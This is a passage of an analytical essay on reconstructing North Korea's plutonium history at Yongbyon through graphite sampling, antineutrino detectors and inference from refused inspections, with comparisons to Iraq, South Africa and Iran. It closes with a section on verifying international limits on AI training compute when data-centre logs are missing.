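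A graphite measurement would be far more precise than these estimates from running dates. If a laboratory measured the boron ratio to within one percent, the error in the 77 kilograms would be 0.6 kilograms. The same precision with samarium, another trace element, would leave an error of 5.6 kilograms. But these figures exclude errors in the reactor model and in the assumed operating history, so the one to five percent error from Trawsfynydd is a better guide to what inspectors could expect.

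Boron-10 may also be running out where the exposure is highest. In the one column of samples for which Kang lists the ratios, only 1.3 percent of it was left at mid-height by 2007. The reactor's lifetime exposure has since roughly doubled, which would reduce this to about 0.02 percent. At that level, slight contamination with natural boron could spoil a sample. Inspectors would probably need a second element there, such as dysprosium, whose isotope ratio changes more slowly.

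### The reactor's operation since 2003

How useful the graphite is for the 1989 question depends on how much the reactor has run since. The reactor stood idle from April 1994 until February 2003. The table gives the plutonium estimates of de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt up to 2018. The last row covers the later running time, using their average rate of 5.6 kilograms a year.

| Period of operation | Plutonium produced |
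|---|---|
| 1986 – April 1994 | 27.6 ± 1.8 kg |
| February 2003 – April 2005 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |
| June 2005 – July 2007 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| August 2013 – October 2015 | 12.1 ± 2.0 kg |
| Early 2016 – spring 2018 | 12.8 ± 2.2 kg |
| July 2021 – April 2026, with a stop in autumn 2024 | About 26 kg |

The range in the first row looks too narrow. Albright's formula gives 22 to 31 kilograms for a burn-up of 500 to 700.

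The table's dates are also uncertain. Dominguez and Smart report in *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA* that the IAEA saw no signs of operation from early December 2018 until it noticed signs of a restart in July 2021. That implies some activity after the spring of 2018, when the reactor stopped according to the table. If it ran normally for the eight months from then until December, it made almost four more kilograms of plutonium, about half the amount in dispute over 1989.

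The reactor was still running in 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea noted that the IAEA had recorded its continued operation in the agency's latest annual report and at the November meeting of its Board (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement*, 2026). The same week, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the reactor "likely continues to operate" (Kumar, *IAEA chief says N. Korea continues uranium enrichment, voices 'serious concern'*, 2026). In April he confirmed a rapid rise in activity at the reactor and the reprocessing plant (BusinessWorld, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*, 2026).

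The reactor's operating periods since 2003 total about 13 years, compared with eight before the 1994 unloading, and it has now produced around 100 kilograms of plutonium over its lifetime. A newer light-water reactor next to it may have added several kilograms, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. That plutonium leaves no trace in the older reactor's graphite, so inspectors would have to account for both reactors if they compared the total estimated from the graphite with North Korea's whole stock.

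### Finding the early plutonium by subtraction

The method gives only a lifetime total. Analysts choose isotopes that are stable or decay extremely slowly, so the ratio depends on neutrons alone and does not show when they arrived. Shorter-lived isotopes would not help much now. Cobalt-60, for example, has a half-life of 5.3 years, so less than one percent of any that formed by 1989 is left, mixed with much more from later operation. A partial replacement of the fuel would not leave a boundary in the graphite either, because the same blocks were there before and after.

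To find how much plutonium North Korea removed before 1994, inspectors would have to estimate the total the reactor has made and subtract all the plutonium made in other fuel. A five percent uncertainty on a total of 100 kilograms is five kilograms, close to the seven to nine kilograms that one refuelling machine could have removed in 1989, and the subtracted amounts have errors too. The following example assumes a secret discharge of eight kilograms and an independent error of five percent on every other quantity.

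| | Sampling between 1994 and 2003 | Sampling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime total from graphite | 36 ± 1.8 kg | 100 ± 5.0 kg |
| Plutonium in the 1994 rods | 28 ± 1.4 kg | 28 ± 1.4 kg |
| Production since 2003 | None | 64 ± 3.2 kg |
| Remainder | 8 ± 2.3 kg | 8 ± 6.1 kg |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error in the last column is √(5.0² + 1.4² + 3.2²) ≈ 6.1 kilograms. The remainder would have been about 3.5 times its error during the freeze, which is good evidence of a discharge, but only 1.3 times its error in 2026, which is weak evidence.

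A better graphite measurement would help only up to a point. Even if inspectors knew the lifetime total to within one percent, the remainder would be 8 ± 3.6 kilograms, with most of the error coming from production since 2003. An error of five percent is also optimistic for that production, because no inspector measured the fuel from most of those years. Production estimates for the periods from 2003 to 2018 have ranges of about ±17 percent. Applying that error to all 64 kilograms would give 8 ± 12 kilograms, a range that includes zero and is therefore not evidence of any remainder.

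The loss of evidence in June 1994 was therefore not immediately permanent. For almost nine years the total recorded in the graphite did not change, and the 1994 rods stayed nearby, in the pond or in cans. Inspectors could have measured both and compared them without knowing where any rod had been in the core. But North Korea would have had to let them drill into the moderator, which is more intrusive than setting rods aside, and it was already refusing detailed measurements of the rods themselves. Each operating period since 2003 has made the subtraction less reliable, and reprocessing destroyed the rods needed for the comparison.

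Sampling the graphite would now require North Korea to stop the reactor and readmit inspectors, who have had no access to the country since 2009, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). If that happened under a disarmament agreement, inspectors would mainly want to know whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium, so they would need the reactor's lifetime total more than the date each kilogram was produced. They could reduce the errors in estimates of recent production by using operating records and measuring any fuel still at the site. They would have to sample the graphite before anyone dismantled the reactor.

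### What antineutrino detectors could have shown in 1994

Graphite measurements are made after a reactor has operated. A detector outside the reactor building could in principle have collected evidence during operation by counting antineutrinos, which are nearly massless particles without electric charge. The fragments of each split nucleus emit about six of them as they decay, and they pass through any shielding an operator could build. A very small number hit hydrogen nuclei in the detector, each producing a positron and a neutron. The positron gives a signal immediately and the neutron gives one slightly later, a delay that helps distinguish antineutrinos from other radiation.

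The antineutrino count is proportional to the reactor's power, but it also depends on the fuel. Plutonium-239 produces about two-thirds as many detectable antineutrinos per fission as uranium-235, and their average energy is slightly lower. As plutonium builds up, the count per megawatt and the average energy both fall, so analysts can estimate power and burn-up separately. If the burn-up is lower than the power history implies, the operators have replaced fuel.

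The physicists Eric Christensen, Patrick Huber and Patrick Jaffke of Virginia Tech applied this to the 1994 crisis in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*. They simulated a detector that would fit in a shipping container and use five tonnes of scintillator, a material that gives off light when radiation passes through it. The detector would register about 95,000 antineutrinos a year if placed twenty metres from the core of the 5 MWe reactor. In their test case, North Korea had replaced the entire first core, containing 8.8 kilograms of plutonium, in 1989.

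The usefulness of an antineutrino detector would have depended on when it was installed. A detector that had run since the reactor started in 1986 could have measured the plutonium removed in 1989 with a standard error of 2.1 kilograms, so the removal of a full core would have been detectable at about four standard errors. By the time inspectors arrived in 1992, a first and a second core could have had the same power and burn-up, so their antineutrino emissions would have been practically identical from then on. A detector installed in May 1992 could have checked the declared burn-up to within about 15 percent by May 1994, but it could not have shown on its own whether the reactor held its first core or its second.

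The three physicists therefore looked for places where the IAEA could have put detectors in time. One was beside the older research reactor, which had been under safeguards since 1977 and stands 1.2 kilometres from the 5 MWe reactor. The older reactor was shut down for about 100 days a year, and a detector there could have picked up antineutrinos from the larger reactor during those periods. Between the 1989 shutdown and the first inspection, the larger reactor would have run at about 8 megawatts if it still held its first core and about 18 if it held a second. The study's figures imply that a detector at this distance would have recorded about 6 antineutrinos in 200 days in the first case and 14 in the second. The physicists calculate that the difference would have been significant at 3.2 standard errors.

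A detector could also have been placed next to the reprocessing waste, which contains strontium-90, ruthenium-106 and cerium-144. The decay chains of these isotopes emit antineutrinos for years after reprocessing. If installed at the Radiochemical Laboratory in November 1992, 25 metres from the waste of a full core, a detector would have picked up a signal of two standard errors after about 55 days. At 100 metres, it would have needed more than ten years. Inspectors would have had to guess the right building, and North Korea could have defeated the measurement by moving the waste.

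| Detector position | Installation | Simulated result if North Korea replaced the whole core |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m from the 5 MWe reactor | 1986 | Replacement visible at about 4 standard errors |
| 20 m from the 5 MWe reactor | May 1992 | Declared burn-up checked to 15%, replacement not visible |
| Research reactor, 1.2 km away | Before the 1989 shutdown | Excess power visible at 3.2 standard errors |
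| 25 m from the waste | November 1992 | Waste visible at 2 standard errors after 55 days |

The study concludes that the IAEA could have known by the end of 1993, with very high confidence, that North Korea had removed and reprocessed a first core. But its calculations leave out false signals from cosmic rays. The study estimates that a detector at ground level beside the research reactor would record about 1,300 false signals for every real one, and that the ratio for the waste would be almost 4,000 to one. It acknowledges that detectors able to reject so many did not exist in the 1990s and still did not exist in 2013. The calculations also leave out countermeasures, although North Korea could have spoiled the distant measurement by keeping the research reactor running. The study makes a good case that the information was physically present outside the buildings, but it does not show that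 the IAEA missed a practical way of collecting it.

### Later proposals for Yongbyon

By the time researchers returned to the subject, they had data from a detector that worked above ground. PROSPECT, a four-tonne detector at Oak Ridge in the United States, cost $5 million and took less than a year to build. It recorded 771 antineutrinos a day at a distance of 7.9 metres from an 85-megawatt research reactor, along with about 930 false signals. Carr, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Neutrino-based tools for nuclear verification and diplomacy in North Korea*, scale these measured rates to Yongbyon:

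real signals per day = 771 × (20 / 85) × (7.9 / 20)² ≈ 28

The first fraction adjusts for the lower power of the 5 MWe reactor and the second for the distance of 20 metres. The false signals stay at about 930 a day because they do not come from the reactor. There would be about 33 false signals for every real one. The 2013 study expected about 0.3 at the same place, so the measured performance is more than 100 times worse.

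Such a detector could still help verify a shutdown. If North Korea agreed to shut the 5 MWe reactor down, the detector could reveal a restart within two weeks in 95 percent of cases. At the more powerful light-water reactor, it would need a day. Carr and colleagues also consider a detector of about 30 tonnes in a tunnel under a nearby mountain, 800 metres away, where rock would block most cosmic rays. This second detector would take about 250 days to detect a restart of the 5 MWe reactor, less than the roughly 400 days the reactor needs to make eight kilograms of plutonium.

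The same researchers are much more pessimistic about detecting replaced fuel. The mix of splitting isotopes changes slowly in a graphite reactor, and this reactor is also small. Even with no false signals, a detector outside the 5 MWe reactor would need more than 500 days to reveal that the operators had exchanged the core. The earlier study's result of four standard errors is consistent with this, because its simulated detector had run for eight years, nearly five of them after the exchange. A detector that slow could not have raised the alarm in time to stop North Korea from reprocessing the fuel.

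| Task | Tested on real reactors | Yongbyon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating lifetime plutonium from graphite | Yes, at Hanford and Trawsfynydd | Simulated |
| Detecting a start or stop from antineutrinos | Yes, since the 1980s | Calculated from PROSPECT's measured rates |
| Measuring power from antineutrinos | Yes, to within 2.5% at Rovno in the Soviet Union | Simulated |
| Following plutonium build-up from antineutrinos | Yes, at light-water power reactors | Simulated |
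| Finding reprocessing waste from antineutrinos | Neither study reports a test | Simulated |

Antineutrino detectors might have been more useful after 2003 than in 1994, because they could have reduced the errors in the subtraction. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* estimates that a low-background detector running from the start of each fuel load would have kept the uncertainty below 0.2 kilograms for each of the two loads irradiated between 2003 and 2007. PROSPECT's false signals make that figure look unattainable for now. With 33 false signals for each real one, a one percent error in the rate of false signals would shift the power estimate by a third.

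De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt examine another way to measure future production, using small metal tags placed in the fuel channels. The tags contain isotopes chosen for their response to neutrons. In their simulation, inspectors could use a gadolinium tag left in the reactor for a year to estimate that year's plutonium production, about 5.8 kilograms, to within 40 grams, even with a two percent measurement error. That margin again includes only measurement error, and the tags are still only a concept. Inspectors would also have to go inside the reactor to place and collect them, whereas an antineutrino detector can stay outside the building.

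## What can be inferred when a state destroys or withholds evidence

North Korea refused to let inspectors sample the suspected waste sites, select rods or measure them in detail during the canning. A 1997 essay from the Hoover Institution at Stanford called it "a good bet" that the country had things to hide. The strength of that inference depends on how likely North Korea would have been to refuse if it had nothing to hide.

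### North Korea's possible reasons

The simplest explanation is concealment. If the operators had replaced much of the core in 1989, the rods could have revealed it, and refusing to let inspectors measure them was the obvious way to hide it. This fits the view of North Korea's aims now held by Robert Gallucci, who led the US side in the talks of 1993 and 1994. In *The U.S. Failure to Disarm North Korea*, Gallucci (2025) writes that Kim Il Sung saw nuclear weapons as essential to his country's survival as early as the 1980s, and that North Korea worked towards them in secret while negotiating a price for giving them up. But he does not discuss the rods, and a state can want nuclear weapons without having removed fuel in 1989.

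A second explanation is that North Korea wanted to trade information about its nuclear past for concessions. In *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, the political scientist Leon Sigal argues that North Korea revealed enough to show that it would make a deal and held back enough to keep its leverage. In May 1992 it declared a reprocessing campaign that US intelligence had not known about, and the same month it offered to give up reprocessing in return for light-water reactors. It had stopped reprocessing in 1991, and it put off unloading the reactor for more than a year. In April 1993 its foreign ministry said that the question of past plutonium was for North Korea and the United States to settle, not for the IAEA.

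Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004) recall that US officials still doubted the offer well after the talks of July 1993. All three had worked on North Korea policy in the Clinton administration, and their account appears in *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*, an excerpt from their book *Going Critical*.

North Korea could have been both bargaining and concealing its past. Sigal himself thinks that it "undoubtedly" reprocessed more plutonium than it admitted. Even if North Korea had diverted nothing, uncertainty would have been useful to it, because a measurement confirming this would have shown that it had no bomb and removed much of its leverage. *North Korean Decision-Making Processes Regarding the Nuclear Issue* (Mansourov 1994) describes a policy, from mid-1992, of neither confirming nor denying that the programme had a military side.

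The bargaining explanation does not easily account for why North Korea destroyed the evidence it was supposedly trying to trade. Sigal reports that on 5 May 1994 Gallucci warned North Korea's chief negotiator that unloading the reactor without setting rods aside would "forever destroy" the IAEA's ability to measure them. A state that wanted to trade that evidence should have left the rods in place. North Korean officials may have believed, however, that their own method of reconstructing the rods' positions would preserve the evidence. In that case, unloading put pressure on Washington while giving up little.

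North Korea's later conduct makes this harder to believe. At a panel with Albright in 2000, Jon Wolfsthal, the former US Energy Department official, said that during the canning the United States and the IAEA had wanted to keep track of which basket each rod came from, and that North Korea "constantly made efforts to mix this up". North Korea's own 1994 offer had depended on those baskets. A state that hopes to trade evidence later has no reason to scramble it, but a state that is hiding an earlier discharge or wants permanent doubt about its arsenal does. This is one official's recollection, without details, but it is more incriminating than the 1994 refusal.

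North Korea itself gave legal reasons. Its foreign ministry set them out most fully in a memorandum reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). Besides the unique status, it made two arguments:

- North Korea's parliament had approved the safeguards agreement on the premise that no depositary of the NPT (one of the governments that keep the treaty's official documents, including the United States) would threaten the country with nuclear weapons.
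- The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party suspend a bilateral treaty if the other commits a material breach. North Korea said the IAEA had done so by inventing inconsistencies and demanding a special inspection on the basis of forged intelligence.

Neither argument is strong. A premise does not become a term of the agreement just because one side's parliament states it at home. The IAEA's Board had reaffirmed the right to special inspections, so requesting one was hardly a breach.

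A government may act on a legal position even when that position is weak. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA who dealt with North Korean officials on a visit in 2007, said in an interview carried by WUWM (2018) that they followed agreements "exceptionally to the letter" and confined inspectors to what the text allowed. The refusal to let inspectors select rods fits that habit, but the dispute of March 1994 fits it less well. North Korea then barred inspectors from taking swabs at the reprocessing plant, although, according to Sigal, the swabs were on a list of activities it had accepted. The memorandum says that the agency would have used the samples to "frame up" new inconsistencies. A guilty state would fear that, but so would an innocent one that thought the first results were wrong. North Korea allowed the swabs in May, after South Korea dropped a precondition for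 the US talks, so the earlier refusal looks more like bargaining than a legal objection.

North Korea also described the unloading as ordinary refuelling. The IAEA had been expecting a refuelling since early 1993, so North Korea may well have had technical reasons to shut the reactor down. But Sigal points out that after a shutdown the fuel could have stayed in the reactor indefinitely, where its cladding would also have stayed dry. A need to refuel also does not explain why North Korea refused to set aside the sample, which Sigal puts at 300 rods.

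Two other possible explanations for North Korea's refusal are unrelated to plutonium. 38 North's *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025), a review of Joel Wit's book *Fallout*, traces North Korea's resistance to wide-ranging inspections to the 1940s. Between 1945 and 1947, the American ambassador Edwin Pauley toured the north to check what Soviet forces were removing, and his maps of its heavy industry later helped US bombers in the Korean War. This history could explain why North Korea would close military sites to inspectors even if it were innocent, but it has little bearing on fuel rods in a reactor whose location everyone knew. Mansourov adds that the officials who handled the nuclear issue had no authority to change policy and tried to anticipate how the leadership would react. Such officials may refuse out of caution, whatever the facts are.

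### How far a refusal should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine these explanations. It multiplies the odds of guilt before the refusal by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often guilty and innocent states refuse:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a guilty state refuses ÷ chance that an innocent state refuses)

Here "guilty" means that the state secretly removed a large amount of fuel. In this example, whose numbers are invented for illustration, a guilty state refuses 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 50 percent. A guilty state is therefore 1.8 times as likely to refuse (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so a refusal changes even odds of guilt to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of about 64 percent. The next table varies the starting probability and how often an innocent state refuses.

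| Chance that an innocent state refuses | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 53% | 82% |

The second or third row is more realistic than the first because North Korea had enough reasons to refuse besides guilt. People who treat the refusal as near-proof of guilt are assuming something like the first row. If an innocent North Korea would have valued uncertainty as much as a guilty one, the refusal is hardly evidence of guilt.

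Consent would have been stronger evidence than refusal. With the original numbers, a guilty state consents 10 percent of the time and an innocent one 50 percent, so consent alone would reduce the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 17 percent, before anyone measured the fuel rods.

Refusals can be counted separately only if the state decides on each request independently. In that case, three refusals with a ratio of 1.8 each would give 1.8³ ≈ 5.8, or a probability of 85 percent. If the state instead has one policy, such as exempting itself from ordinary inspections, it will refuse all three requests or none. The second and third refusals then add nothing, and the probability stays at 64 percent.

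An act is stronger evidence of guilt when few innocent states would have a reason to do it. Suppose that, among states that had already refused measurements, a guilty one would mix up the baskets 60 percent of the time and an innocent one 15 percent. Mixing them up would then be four times as likely for a guilty state, which would raise the probability of guilt from 64 to 88 percent. These figures are also guesses, but they show why scrambling the baskets once can count for more than several refusals.

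A state's refusal to allow an inspection does not reveal how much it is hiding. North Korea would have had reason to keep inspectors away whether it had concealed 200 grams of plutonium or ten kilograms. Dust from the reprocessing plant already indicated that some undeclared reprocessing was likely. The refusal could strengthen that suspicion a little, but it could not support an estimate of one or two weapons.

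The IAEA's Board could find North Korea in breach simply for preventing verification, so it did not have to make this inference. That rule makes sense because it keeps a state from benefiting by withholding evidence.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq shows how the inference can fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them, and that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest without inspectors or adequate records. In 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons, but it did not acknowledge until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

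Inspectors then tried to reconstruct what Iraq had destroyed. They had some success with missiles, because they could dig up engines and other parts and count them. Liquids were much harder to account for. Iraq said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax, but soil samples could show only that someone had dumped anthrax at a site, not how much. In January 2003 Hans Blix, by then head of the UN inspections in Iraq, told the Security Council that there was no convincing evidence that the anthrax had been destroyed.

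The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons of mass destruction, found no militarily significant stocks and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. This resembles the explanation that North Korea kept its reactor's past uncertain to strengthen its bargaining position.

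Those who suspected Iraq of concealment in 1991 were right, but it was a mistake to infer from the missing records that Iraq still had the weapons in 2003. By then it could not have fully proved that it had destroyed them, even if it had cooperated completely. When an innocent state is as unable to supply the evidence as a guilty one, failure to supply it is not evidence of guilt. North Korea has been in a similar position since it reprocessed the 1994 rods. It is responsible for the loss, but its inability to produce the rods now is not further evidence of what it did in 1989.

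South Africa had also made nuclear material in secret, in far larger amounts than were in dispute in North Korea. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. As at Yongbyon, the IAEA had to find out whether the state had declared all its material, in this case highly enriched uranium. But South Africa had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant and handed them over. Inspectors used them to calculate how much the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. They could also visit sites outside the declaration and question former staff. The agency found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

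South Africa also destroyed most of the technical documents on the design and manufacture of its weapons before disclosing the program. This did not ruin its credibility, because accounting for its nuclear material depended on the enrichment records, which survived. Records alone were not sufficient, since a state can falsify them. South Africa's government had decided to give up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it let inspectors check the records against physical evidence. North Korea offered records in 1994 but refused an audit of them that July.

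### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the current example of a state withholding evidence. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November 2026 that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities, and inspectors had never seen the new plant.

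The agency last put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched up to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. That enrichment level is a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. By November 2025, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the affected sites, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that in February 2026 the agency could give no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium.

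At Yongbyon, inspectors knew where the fuel rods were but not where each had been in the reactor core. In Iran, they have been unable to account for the enriched uranium since June 2025. That gap in knowledge is easier to repair, because uranium's enrichment stays practically constant and inspectors could weigh and sample whatever Iran showed them. If some were missing, though, they might not be able to tell whether Iran had hidden it or bombs had scattered or buried it.

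Iran has an unusually good innocent reason to refuse monitoring. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack. Iran also reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. An attacker could use a list of where the uranium is to choose targets, so even a state with no weapons programme might withhold it. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of whether Iran intends to build a bomb.

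The threat of attack does not release Iran from its obligations, however. In a later report, the IAEA (2026) says it reminded Iran that it must report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their nuclear material. The threat also does not explain all of Iran's conduct. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming safeguards, but Iran took no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended the agreement after the agency's Board passed a resolution on Iran that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. North Korea reacted similarly in June 1994, when it left the IAEA after the Board suspended the agency's aid to the country.

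The IAEA can reasonably become more worried as Iran continues to refuse inspections, even if it learns nothing new about Iran's intentions. Each month without inspections gives Iran more time to move or enrich its uranium unobserved, and makes it harder to establish later what stock it has now.

### Why the United States put future production first

The Clinton administration did not know what had happened at Yongbyon in 1989, and it gradually decided that finding out could wait. Steve Fetter, the physicist behind the graphite method, suggested in March 1993 that stopping further bomb-making should take priority over counting past bombs. Sigal reports that the administration moved towards this policy in October. Gallucci thought it was "nuts" to pin down "the eight or two or no kilograms from the past" while North Korea accumulated hundreds.

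The plutonium quantities support his view. The disputed discharge of 1989 probably involved no more than seven to nine kilograms of plutonium, while the rods unloaded in 1994 contained about 25. North Korea was also building a 50 MWe reactor, due for completion in 1995, that according to Fischer could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms a year. At that rate, it would have produced the disputed amount in about two months.

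The administration did not follow this priority consistently. Before the unloading, a senior official said that if the IAEA risked losing track of a large quantity of plutonium, it should accept North Korea's plan. But the administration did not want to repudiate the agency in public, and in May Gallucci made setting rods aside a condition for further talks. Wit and colleagues write that the unloading crossed a "red line" and started the move towards confrontation. Sigal blames US policy for the confrontation, arguing that the United States let a dispute about the reactor's past endanger its chance to stop future production.

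On 3 June 1994, Gallucci said that the ability to learn about the reactor's past was "seriously eroded" but not destroyed, since information from North Korea and samples from the waste sites could still help. After the crisis, Washington returned to its earlier priority of stopping further plutonium production. The Agreed Framework froze production at once but postponed the full accounting of the past. As Fischer summarized it, the United States could live with uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not with further separation, even under safeguards.

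In *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, the three former officials defend this choice by asking whether Americans were safer with the agreement than without it. They argue that an agreement can pass this test even if the other side cheats, as long as the cheating does not leave the United States at a serious disadvantage. The agreement did well on plutonium. Another passage from *Going Critical*, on the Center for American Progress website, notes that North Korea neither produced nor separated plutonium during the eight-year freeze, although it was secretly working on uranium enrichment. At five to 6.6 kilograms a year, the 5 MWe reactor alone could have made 40 to 53 kilograms in that time. The larger reactors could have added far more, but the Hoover Institution essay questions whether they were as close to completion as officials said.

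That essay also makes the sharpest criticism, that the United States overlooked a flagrant treaty violation and rewarded it with reactors worth billions of dollars. The United States left North Korea's own plants and fuel in place, so North Korea could threaten to restart them, which the essay compares to paying a blackmailer for a photograph without getting the negative. The author saw little prospect that the disputed inspections would take place, and they never did. South Korea had resisted the delay in October 1994, and the IAEA was unhappy that it would have to wait at least five years. Albright said in 2000 that shifting attention from the past to the future had been a useful strategy at first, but that nobody had expected the inspections to take so long to begin.

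Fischer observes that none of the critics seemed able to offer a credible alternative. That is a good answer to those who wanted the inspections before any agreement, since insisting on them had nearly led to war. But Gallucci's comparison of kilograms doesn't account for the fact that a country's first bomb changes what it can threaten much more than its tenth. A small amount of past plutonium can therefore matter out of proportion to its weight.

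The delay was also easier to justify than the failure to protect the evidence in the meantime. Recording each rod's basket and gamma spectrum during the canning would not have interfered with the freeze. But by then the United States had little reason to hold up the work over North Korea's refusal, because the cans kept the corroding fuel stable and out of the reprocessing plant. The United States had more leverage in 1994, when it was offering reactors and oil, but the terms Fischer lists for storing and disposing of the fuel include nothing about preserving its history.

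## What would remain if logs of past AI computing were deleted

An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models could face the problem the IAEA faced in 1992, when it had to check North Korea's account of its nuclear activities in years before inspectors had access. To train a model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The developer can then use those weights for years, so a model trained in secret before the agreement, or between two inspections, would keep its value, as separated plutonium does.

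Governments usually express a limit on AI training as a number of arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposes verifying such limits through compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and inspectors test the entries. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, takes the same approach. If an operator deletes its past records, inspectors have to estimate the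 missing chip-hours from other evidence.

### What a compute log contains

A compute log records which jobs ran on which AI chips and when. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, typically records who submitted each job and when it started and stopped. Monitoring software adds readings of each chip's activity, memory use and power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these routine readings to distinguish training from other work, even when operators try to disguise the training. The training program also logs its progress and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at successive stages.

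A job list alone would be weak evidence of what the chips computed. It might show that 20,000 chips worked on one job for 90 days, but the operator names the job and could list a language model as a weather simulation. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that operators also declare the weights, data, code and intermediate results, and how heavily they used the chips.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has records of which machines the developer used, and the developer has the training records and checkpoints. A developer that owns its data centre may hold all of these itself. Separate copies are also less reassuring when a government is behind the violation. Baker and colleagues plan for a case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers all work together against the inspectors.

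### How much training fits into a gap

Suppose the log is missing for 20,000 chips over 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chip in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this rate:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This would not have reached the reporting threshold in the US order, but it is enough to train a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed data about the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some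 that set new performance records.

The statement covers most of the models, but not all. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have needed more compute. A violator would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, which the company believes are more efficient than its competitors'. So the gap is large enough to train a model comparable to some of the best of 2026, but only if the violator is a skilled developer.

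Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold would cover the gap, but the 20,000 chips would pass it in about 15 days, so even a monthly inspection could miss a run that began and ended between visits.

### Chip records, electricity and bills

Records of chip purchases and locations give an upper limit on past computing, just as the reactor's thermal power limits the plutonium it could have made. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make them. But the limit is loose for anyone who owns many chips. An operator with 200,000 chips that could account for 90 percent of its chip-hours over 90 days would leave a gap equal to 20,000 chips running the whole time, the same as in the example. Epoch AI,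 a research organisation, puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, so 20,000 chips are a thousandth of the total. Chips that buyers smuggled, or obtained before tracking began, may be missing from the records.

Electricity bills show whether the chips could have been running. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. One advantage of the bills is that the power company has its own copy. But the same 60 gigawatt-hours could have been used to train a forbidden model, train several permitted ones, or answer users' questions.

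Even a perfect record of power use would leave a lot of room for hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, study an operator who declares some work and secretly does more on the same chips. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Inspectors have to allow for the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used. The operator can do that work with less energy and use the difference for hidden computing.

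Using measurements from NVIDIA's older A100 chips, the researchers calculated how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, which is above one because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of that maximum. With the most restrictive extra checks, the limit fell to 0.059.

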